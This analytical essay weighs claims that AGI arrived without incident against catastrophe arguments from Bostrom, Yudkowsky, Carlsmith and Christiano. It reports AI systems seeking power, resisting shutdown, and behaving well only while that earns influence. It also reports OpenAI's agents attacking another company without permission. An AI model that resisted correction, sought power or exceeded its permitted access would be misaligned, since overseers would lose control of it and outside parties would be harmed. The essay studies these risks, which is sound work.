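At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence*. He said many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had expressed "actually don't come at the AGI moment". He expected the world to go on mostly as before, with a faster economy, followed by "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. This is his clearest statement that the serious dangers lie beyond AGI. Again he offered no definition, and it isn't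 clear whether "long" referred to time or to gains in ability. If AI systems speed up AI research, large gains might take only a short time.

OpenAI had taken a different position a year earlier, writing in its 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond" that AGI itself would come with "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Beebom calls the change a flip-flop, which seems partly fair. But Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, which opened his lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes Altman as writing in 2015 that "superhuman machine intelligence" was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So Altman had linked extinction to superhuman machines long before DealBook, and the harms in the 2023 post fall short of extinction. If he changed his mind, it seems to have been about those lesser harms, but this is uncertain because he didn't list the concerns he was postponing.

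He returned to the subject in autumn 2025, in an interview with the investment firm a16z. He said AGI would "go whooshing by" and would not be the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. He thought this would hold even if AI was doing "kind of crazy AI research", because societies adapt far better than people expect and the change would be more continuous than he had thought. He was claiming both that no date would stand out and that society would cope, but his reasoning better supports the second claim. The public's ability to adapt doesn't limit how fast AI can improve inside a laboratory, where people who fear a fast takeoff expect it to begin.

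People who quote Altman on AGI whooshing by should also quote his warnings from the same interview. Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we’re ready* reports him saying that the lack of a "really scary giant risk" so far doesn't mean the technology will never produce one. He also expected "some bad stuff" to happen.

By December 2025 he was suggesting that AGI might already be in the past. On the Big Technology Podcast he admitted that "we never defined that" and proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He said the world hadn't changed that much, though it would in the long term. He called the present a "fuzzy period" in which some people, in growing numbers, think that AGI exists. His claim that there is no single date is a proposal about how to use a word, and people could adopt it without learning anything new about what the models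 can do.

Altman did propose a definition of superintelligence, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. It is a system that can do a better job as President of the United States, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person can, even with AI to help. If a president with an AI adviser does worse than the AI alone, then the president's own judgement makes the results worse, and people who care mainly about results will want to overrule the AI less and less often, or to do without the president's judgement. Altman's new milestone is therefore close to the situation that arguments about loss of control describe.

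Altman's statements in 2026 are less relaxed. VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, a blog post about an interview he gave in India early that year, reports him saying that AGI is close, that superintelligence is not far off and that takeoff is faster than he originally expected. A blog post is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, he was still predicting AGI within months of proposing that everyone treat it as having already arrived, presumably because he had a higher standard in mind.

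In August 2026 Sam Altman told the podcaster David Senra, "I think I was wrong about a few things". Gizmodo quotes the remark, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* covers more of the conversation. Altman had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but he said the economy had "so much inertia" because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He still does his own email by hand, he said, though he has software that could do much of it. He was grateful for the inertia because it would make the transition smoother. He also partly blamed the delay on a "product failure", since nobody had yet found AI's equivalent of the iPhone.

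This is good evidence for slow absorption, particularly because Altman has commercial reasons to claim the opposite. It also suggests that his late-2024 forecast was better than his 2023 expectations. But his example is awkward, because although people did keep going to Blockbuster after Netflix started posting DVDs, as he said, Blockbuster went bankrupt a few years later.

In the same conversation he named two dangers, that people could lose control of a very powerful AI and that too much power could end up with one company, model or person. He did not say he had been wrong about risk. He also said that the smartest models are now about as smart as the smartest people and are about to become smarter.

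### How much "roughly human" covers

Altman's picture of a quiet arrival depends partly on comparing AGI to the transistor, the tiny switch inside every computer chip. He called it his favourite historical parallel for AGI in Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Transistors are cheap and in everything, and few people care who made the ones in their phone. He expected AGI to spread the same way. He also guessed that in five years a website with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model.

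Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that this treats AGI as one fixed level of ability. Transistors are interchangeable but people are not, and "roughly human" covers all of them, so it matters enormously which humans a system resembles, and in which respects. A system that matches a typical office clerk could deal with a lot of correspondence. One that matches the best computer-security researchers could break into banks, and its owner could run thousands of copies at once. Only the second has much to do with the strong sense of AGI, though both are roughly human.

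Mowshowitz also sees no reason why progress should stop near the human level, and he thinks it very unlikely that it will, though he doesn't rule it out. Altman's picture would make more sense if progress did stop there, because rival models would then have about the same ability and become cheap and interchangeable. But Altman himself said in August 2026 that models are about to overtake the smartest people, which is hard to reconcile with such a stop.

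The two men disagree less about the launch itself. Mowshowitz thinks it quite possible that most people will hardly notice when a company releases the first AGI-level product. A quiet launch need not reassure him, because he thinks people often ignore rapid growth until it reaches them and could go on as normal until well after it was too late to change course.

### Cowen's test by use

Cowen is unusual in this group because he named a date. On April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* that the model was AGI, "seriously". He gave no definition and dismissed benchmarks. Instead, he suggested that readers ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. This tests the weak sense at most, since it involves only answers to questions.

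He also wrote that AGI, however you define it, is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. The post doesn't discuss danger.

Cowen also predicted that the prices of securities such as shares would not move significantly. He thought that prices already reflected rapid progress in AI, and he doubted that investors cared about 16 April. Flat prices would not favour his view of o3 over most others, because prices would also have stayed flat if o3 was not AGI, or if it was AGI and investors had not noticed.

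Marcus replied the next day in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Much of the reply is personal, but it makes two serious objections. The first is that Cowen ignored existing definitions of AGI, including those of the people who coined the term, and replaced the usual idea of a system that can do anything cognitive a human can do with his own impression. The second is that he never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. Marcus also pointed to errors that users found within hours. In one person's trials, o3 added whole numbers correctly only about 87% of the time, while a pocket calculator does this perfectly. Even Ethan Mollick, a business professor and AI enthusiast, would only call o3 "jagged AGI", because its abilities were so uneven.

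Marcus's objections weaken the claim that o3 was AGI but not the claim about slow absorption. They also affect what anyone can learn from the uneventful months after o3's release on 16 April 2025. If o3 was a good chatbot rather than AGI, those months are very weak evidence about AGI in any sense.

### Nadella and Huang

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, was more dismissive of declaring AGI. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described companies' own claims to have reached it as benchmark hacking, and said the real test would be the world economy growing at 10%. He also objected to defining AGI by the work people do, because that work changes. If AI sorts his email, he can spend the time reviewing the few drafts that matter, which is a new kind of mental work. On this view, what counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing, so no single date could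 mark when AI passed it.

Later that year, Patel asked Nadella about a model that learns on the job everywhere at once and pools what it learns, which might resemble an intelligence explosion. Nadella accepted that one such model, deployed everywhere with access to all the data, would win outright, but he didn't expect that to happen. Customers already use several competing models, as they use several kinds of database, and he thought this would continue across industries and countries. He was arguing that no single company or model will dominate, which leaves open whether several competing systems could be dangerous.

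Huang's statement of March 2026 is the easiest to misread, because the headline left out the question. Fridman based his billion-dollar test on a definition of AGI that he called perhaps ridiculous, a system that could essentially do Huang's job. It would have to found the company and grow it by innovating, finding customers, selling to them and managing a team of agents and humans. Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away, and Huang replied, "I think it's now."

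In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang explains how he read the question: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." An AI agent might make a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, and the business might close soon afterwards. Two billion customers at that price would bring in a billion dollars. But Huang is arguing that an agent could get lucky once. Fridman had asked about growing and running a company, and Huang's answer leaves out most of the difficult parts. Huang himself gave agents no chance of building Nvidia. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasts the remark with recent research papers that propose new ways to measure AGI and conclude that nobody has reached it.

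Huang then argued for slow absorption. AI researchers had predicted that radiologists would be the first to lose their jobs, and he said that computers had become superhuman at analysing images by about 2020. Yet the number of radiologists grew. He explained this by distinguishing a job's purpose from its tasks: a radiologist's purpose is to help diagnose disease, and reading scans is one of the tasks. When software reads scans faster, hospitals can treat more patients, so they need more radiologists. This explanation works as long as machines do only part of the job. Huang conceded that people whose job is a single task are likely to be in trouble. A system that was AGI in the economic sense could also take over a radiologist's other tasks.

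### Why Narayanan and Kapoor say AGI is not a milestone

Altman, Nadella and Huang were speaking off the cuff. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more systematic case in May 2025, partly in response to the excitement about o3. Their essay "AGI is not a milestone", in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, defends all three parts of the view that AGI will pass quietly. They put the third part differently, denying that there is any level at which people must lose control rather than saying that the great dangers begin at some later level.

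Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded, and it immediately affected the war and world politics. They think AGI's arrival will have no immediate impact, and that nobody will be able to observe it, since no particular level of ability has special significance.

They attribute the delay to diffusion, the process by which a technology spreads through firms and institutions. A model might diagnose illnesses better than most doctors, but before it helps many patients, someone has to turn it into a reliable product, hospitals have to train their staff and reorganise their work, and lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for mistakes. A better model does little to speed up these steps. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. They say the Industrial Revolution was remarkable because its growth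 lasted, even though that growth averaged less than 3% a year, too little to meet Nadella's test of 10%.

They use the same point against definitions of AGI that refer to its effects. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which society shouldn't and won't. So OpenAI's charter definition describes the world as much as the system, and they think testing for it in a laboratory would be a "category error". They conclude that people can only recognise AGI in retrospect. This is a problem for anyone who cites their essay to show that AGI has arrived harmlessly, because if it is too early to tell whether a system is AGI, it is also too early to say that AGI has arrived.

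Slow diffusion is a strong argument about jobs and growth but a weaker one about catastrophe, because it applies only to harms that depend on wide adoption. A criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid doesn't have to wait for other organizations to adopt it, and neither does a laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one.

For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a different argument, which has roughly these steps:

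1. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and it belongs to the system.
2. Power is the ability to change the environment, and it depends on the access that people give the system.
3. People can withhold power from a system at any level of capability.
4. So there is no critical level of capability at which humanity can no longer stay in control.
5. So the news that a system has reached some level, under the name of AGI or any other, has no implications for safety.

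They illustrate the difference between capability and power with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei lists proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, alongside acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, which are powers, as if one came with the other. Huang made a related point about people when he told Fridman that he is still in charge of the roughly 60 experts who report to him, though he considers each of them "superhuman" in their own subject.

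Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Some capabilities are themselves ways of getting power. A system that is very good at finding security flaws may gain access that nobody gave it, and a very persuasive one may talk someone into giving it more. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company without permission. Huang's comparison with experts is also doubtful, since experts have careers and reputations to protect and can't copy themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor say they answer objections about superhuman persuasion, deception and races between companies in a longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*. They also expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, as with self-driving cars, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons. That may happen, but the third step then depends on companies and governments choosing well,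 which isn't guaranteed.

The conclusion about declarations is easier to accept than the argument for it, and even someone who expects a catastrophe could accept that conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop, and they want early warning systems for it. They also note that AGI could exist long before such a loop, or long after it. If so, people worried about safety should watch for specific abilities and for the access that systems have, since neither is clear from a company's announcement about AGI.

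### What the label was worth in court and in a contract

For several years a great deal of money depended on whether a system counted as AGI. In a complaint filed in a California court on 29 February 2024, Musk argued that OpenAI had broken an agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, and he asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, so a ruling in his favour would have put GPT-4 outside it. As evidence he cited GPT-4's exam results, including the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on an exam for wine stewards. He also cited the "Sparks" paper by Microsoft's own researchers, though it made a more cautious claim than his.

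The complaint is also a good example of equivocation. Musk defines AGI in the weak sense, as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human. But when he calls AGI perhaps the greatest existential threat to humanity, he is describing a machine that can solve nearly any task better than people can. The exam results might show that GPT-4 was AGI in the weak sense, but not that it was this more capable machine. If he had meant the same thing both times, he would have been telling the court that perhaps the greatest threat to humanity had been on sale for almost a year, yet his main grievance was about who controlled it.

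OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). The case that reached trial two years later, in federal court, was different. The four claims left before trial were unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust (Quartz, 2026), and none of them required anyone to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. The judge made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict did not address whether GPT-4 was AGI, and Musk said he would appeal.

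The licence Musk had complained about was part of an arrangement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In Musk's account, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when AGI had been achieved. A later test, about $100 billion in profits, was measurable but had little to do with intelligence.

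This arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. Beebom reports that many analysts read Altman's DealBook remarks this way. If AGI was a modest milestone that would come soon, OpenAI could threaten to declare it and get better terms. But Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason not to declare AGI, because admitting that it already had AGI would have helped his case. Since OpenAI had motives on both sides, they are a poor guide to whether Altman was right.

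In October 2025 the two companies changed the terms to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide, given that people tend to raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. As far as is publicly known, the panel never had to make that decision. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft described a new agreement in identical text that does not mention AGI.

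| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No procedure mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
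| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

Neither company explicitly announced that it had removed the AGI clause. Willison infers it from the phrase about technology progress and notes that The Verge drew the same conclusion. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows the company closely, agrees. The inference seems safe for the payments, since they now have a fixed end date, but a little less certain for the research rights, because the full contract is not public.

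Brockman announced "the AGI era" a little over four months later. Under the published terms, such an announcement no longer ended Microsoft's licence or OpenAI's payments. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI companies would have other reasons to claim AGI, such as supporting their valuations and attracting talented staff. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public.

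## The abilities that catastrophe arguments depend on

In most catastrophe arguments, the danger begins when AI reaches some level of ability. That level varies between arguments, and it differs a good deal from the definitions of AGI used in essays to claim that it has already arrived.

### Bostrom's two thresholds

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humanity's possible future with the present position of gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, because people are cleverer. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them in the same way. The comparison only works for machines well above us, so it gives no particular reason to fear a machine about as clever as a typical person.

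Bostrom also says a system could take over once it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Unlike superintelligence, this advantage depends on how strong the opposition is. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A system could therefore do terrible harm without reaching Bostrom's threshold.

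It is hard to say how large an advantage has to be to be decisive. Members of Katja Grace's online reading group on this chapter discussed historical cases (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, but they had many local allies and brought diseases to which the population had no immunity. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but one reader doubted that a handful of them would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had just survived losing much of its territory and industry.

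The group also discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could produce a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. The idea of one system taking over the world therefore depends heavily on a fast takeoff, though several of the arguments below do not.

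### What Yudkowsky means by AGI

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky, opens by calling AGI "a lethally dangerous technology". This makes it an obvious target for anyone who thinks that AGI has come and done little harm. But Yudkowsky has a much more capable system in mind than the models that people were calling AGI in 2023. He gives several examples of the level at which he thinks an unaligned system would kill everyone:

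- It could design self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put the ingredients together.
- It could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.
- It could treat people as machinery to manipulate, and has some way of communicating with them.

He argues that a system with enough cognitive power could make itself independent of human infrastructure without difficulty, and that losing a conflict with it might look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. He thinks people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

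Yudkowsky doesn't use "AGI" entirely consistently. He also mentions "relatively weak AGIs", which people might manage to keep isolated from the world, so he doesn't reserve the word for systems that could overpower humanity. A critic who quotes only his opening line could understandably misread it. But the argument is about a dangerous level of capability, and a model can be AGI in the weak sense and fall far short of that level.

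Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares avoided this problem in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare reports that they don't use the term AGI because people disagree so much about it. The "it" in the title is superintelligence. A sympathetic *Book Review* adds a condition that the title leaves out, that it is built "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". The reviewer would also put "probably" before "dies". In AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it unless something unusual prevents this.

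This claim is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, so years of living with weaker models can't directly refute it. For the same reason, the claim is hard to test before it is too late. Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven and lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A quiet arrival mainly provides evidence about the period before superhuman AI, and perhaps a little about how hard alignment is, but almost none about whether a superhuman system would overthrow humanity.

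### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the most useful source on this subject because it specifies the abilities he is worried about. He defines a dangerous system by three properties and doesn't require it to be AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. He remarks that some people use "AGI" to mean little more than "the special sauce".

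**Advanced capability** means that the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can count as one if they automate the tasks almost completely. Because Carlsmith requires only *some* set of tasks, a system that was superb at hacking and persuasion might qualify even if it couldn't diagnose a rash or write a decent poem. This definition requires less breadth than the weak sense of AGI but much more skill.

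**Agentic planning** means that a system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The standard is fairly low. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets it, but a thermostat does not. The objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or the same in every situation, and a system can qualify even if it has no objectives until someone gives it a task.

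A system that can only answer questions can also be an agentic planner, if it chooses its answers in order to bring something about. This complicates the Nature comment's comparison with the Oracle of Delphi. But a system that merely writes a good business plan when asked would not be an agentic planner, since it isn't using the plan to promote an objective of its own.

A system has **strategic awareness** if the model of the world it uses in planning represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system can work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because its model covers only the Go board. Today's chatbots can discuss both questions fluently, but that doesn't settle whether they have strategic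 awareness, because a system must also use this knowledge when it makes plans.

These three properties matter because they make possible an accident in which the system resists being stopped. Contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it can't act to prevent the cleanup. A system that plans, and understands that being turned off would keep it from reaching its objective, might try to prevent the shutdown. If it is also better than people at hacking or persuasion, it might succeed.

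Carlsmith deliberately made his definition broad. He says he has never heard of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and that his definition probably includes some systems that aren't very threatening. So if a system with all three properties had already arrived quietly, that would show that the first step of his argument was true, without refuting the argument as a whole.

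### Six premises and a probability

The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and the last column below shows the product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
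| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
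| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In the third premise, Carlsmith asks whether a system would avoid seeking power in the situations it will actually meet. He doesn't ask whether it would behave well in every conceivable situation, which he expects to be very difficult to achieve. A dog that would bite only a man in a bear costume is safe in practice if it never meets one. Developers can therefore make a system safer by changing its objectives, limiting its abilities or controlling where they use it. This is partly why Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of only 40%.

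The damage in the fourth premise is large, but people could recover from it. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion. He therefore treats permanent disempowerment as a separate premise, and he thinks people would probably prevent it.

Carlsmith does not assume that takeoff is fast, that AI systems improve themselves or that one system comes to dominate. He points out that chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to the world, even though no single person rules it. Several competing AI systems could leave people in a similar position. This version differs significantly from the one that relies on a decisive strategic advantage, so evidence for a slow takeoff does not by itself defeat his argument.

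The total of about 5% looks more precise than it is. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worries that the whole picture is just one very specific way things could go, and that most of the people he talks to about it share his concern. But the figure leaves out catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as those caused by people misusing AI. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so we can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

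### Which premises a quiet arrival could touch

If the successes of recent models change the probability of premise 1 at all, they raise it. Someone who became certain of premise 1 and kept Carlsmith's other figures would get a total probability of about 8% instead of 5%. The arrival of AGI would be reassuring on balance only if good news about AI's behaviour outweighed this increase.

New evidence could make premise 2 more or less likely. Carlsmith's doubts about it come from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, or networks that don't really plan, might be good enough for most work. His doubts would be better supported if chatbots that only respond to questions had taken over most valuable tasks. But developers are putting a lot of effort into agents that can carry out long tasks with little help, which suggests they see considerable value in planning.

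A quiet arrival probably bears most on premise 3. If many systems with all three properties were in use and hardly any sought power, that would be good evidence that safe ones aren't much harder to build than unsafe ones. To offset certainty about premise 1, this evidence would have to lower the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 26%, which doesn't seem like an absurdly large change. But AGI in the weak sense need not have the three properties. Good behaviour by a system that doesn't plan, or doesn't understand what power would do for it, is much weaker evidence, and even if a system does both, its good behaviour may not carry over to more capable systems.

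No AI system has caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. This counts against premise 4 only if people have already deployed misaligned systems with all three properties, because the premise is about what happens after that. Before then, Carlsmith would also expect the damage to be small.

Premise 5 depends on how well people correct failures. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. If AGI arrived without any incidents, we would learn very little about this, because nobody would have had anything to correct. A few frightening incidents followed by a competent response might be more reassuring. Premise 6 is mostly a judgement about what makes the future valuable, so evidence of how AI has behaved so far could do little to change it.

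### Gradual arguments and the calm they predict

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith all imagine systems that take power. In arguments for a gradual catastrophe, people could lose control even if no system ever tried to take it.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways this could happen. One begins with the fact that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to reduce crime, or to make someone feel well informed than to make them well informed. As such systems come to run more of society, the measurable goals displace the ones people care about. For a while, people notice the gap and choose better measures, but eventually the systems' reasoning becomes too complicated for people to keep doing this.

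In Christiano's other story, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, and they behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. The crisis comes when society depends heavily on these systems and a shock, such as a war, causes many failures at once. Neither story requires a single superintelligent agent with a plan to take over the world. But Christiano doesn't mean that the systems in the first story are narrow tools without goals, though readers have often understood it that way.

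*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that doesn't require even the influence-seekers. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well largely because they need people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyer has earned some too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and the share of output that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for more than a century.

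If AI does most of the work more cheaply, both halves of this arrangement weaken, even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone. Money no longer goes mainly to workers, so businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and students stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but the companies that profit from replacing them can use their growing wealth to influence politics too.

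This argument depends on a different level of ability. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that are more competitive than people in almost all of society's functions, including decision-making, art and companionship. That is close to the economic sense of AGI, but it also requires low cost and wide adoption. Chatbots that are AGI only in the weak sense would not be enough, although they might begin the process.

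The early stage, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, could be very pleasant. People remain well off but have a shrinking share of economic influence, and "apparent prosperity" may hide the change. Suppose the economy triples in size while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 30%. Their total income has still risen by half, so most people would probably say that things were going well. Workers might also receive income from investments or from the state. People struggle to afford necessities only in the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

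So someone who holds this view should not be surprised that AGI in the weak sense arrived without a disaster. The lack of a disaster isn't evidence for the view either, since people who think AI is perfectly safe also expected none. A better test is whether the underlying changes that the view predicts are happening. If the labour share stays near 60% and hospitals keep hiring more radiologists, people are still needed, and by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning institutions still have reason to serve them. A long, steep fall in the labour share would be worrying even during an economic boom.

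The argument also needs AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It finds that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people could still do many valuable things that machines could not, disempowerment would presumably stall too. Altman, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow, which would delay disempowerment, but this is a weaker objection because the argument doesn't depend on speed.

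### Six abilities in five definitions

The table below compares what a system needs to meet the definition in each of five texts. "Unstated" means that the definition doesn't settle whether the ability is required, even if its author discusses the ability elsewhere.

| | Noema essay | Nature comment | OpenAI's charter | Carlsmith's system | Bostrom's superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Required | Required | Required | Not required | Required |
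| Expert-level skill | Not required | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Long unaided work | Not required | Not required | Required | Unstated | Unstated |
| Goals held across situations | Unstated | Not required | Unstated | Not required | Unstated |
| Strategic awareness | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Required | Unstated |
| Ability to resist correction | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Not required | Unstated |

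A few of these entries are debatable. The Nature comment cites expert-level results, but only as evidence, since its standard is ordinary human ability. The charter doesn't mention how long a system must work alone, though "highly autonomous" seems to cover this. Carlsmith allows a system's planning to come in short episodes, but a system probably couldn't automate scientific research without working alone for long periods. Bostrom's definition doesn't mention understanding power, but a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains would presumably understand it very well.

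The first two columns have almost nothing in common with Carlsmith's, so someone could build AGI as either essay defines it without building the system that worries him, or vice versa.

None of the five definitions requires a system to be able to resist correction, but every argument about loss of control depends on some system having this ability. Proponents try to derive it from other abilities. Yudkowsky argues that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", meaning that for almost any goal, a system that plans well enough will see that being switched off would prevent it from succeeding. He adds that he and his colleagues at MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent design for an agent that would let people shut it down without actively wanting them to. Carlsmith addresses whether resistance would succeed only in his fifth premise, to which he gives less than even odds. Critics who accept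 that very capable AI is coming can still dispute that the ability to resist correction follows from other abilities, and this may be a stronger objection than disputing the definition of AGI.

### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, objects to the concept of AGI itself. The subtitle of his journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". He had made the case in an earlier paper, "The Myth of AGI". According to *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), an announcement by the Internet Governance Project, which he directs, that paper finds three connected fallacies in scenarios of AI doom. The first is the idea that a machine could have a general intelligence like ours. The second is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human traits such as desires of their own. The third is the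 assumption that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited power over the physical world and over institutions.

If Mueller is right that general intelligence in machines is a confused idea, then it is just as confused to say that AGI has arrived and turned out to be harmless as to say that it will kill us. His objection therefore doesn't support people who take comfort in the claim that AGI arrived without doing harm.

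It also weakens the catastrophe arguments less than it may seem to, because their proponents can restate most of them without the word. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on it. We can ask whether a system hacks better than the best human hackers, whether it carries out plans, and whether those plans allow for people switching it off, even if "general intelligence" makes no sense. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks his premises down further into claims that researchers can compare with evidence. One is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and will be able to tell whether they are in training or in use.

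The charge of anthropomorphism is harder to avoid by changing the vocabulary, because we normally use the words "objectives" and "planning" about people. Carlsmith admits that confusion about such concepts is one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. His defence is that a system only has to behave enough like a planner for us to predict what it will do by treating it as one. It doesn't need desires or feelings. This approach works well for AlphaGo, whose moves make sense as attempts to win. It is less clear how well it works for language models, which can seem to pursue an aim in one conversation and drop it in the next.

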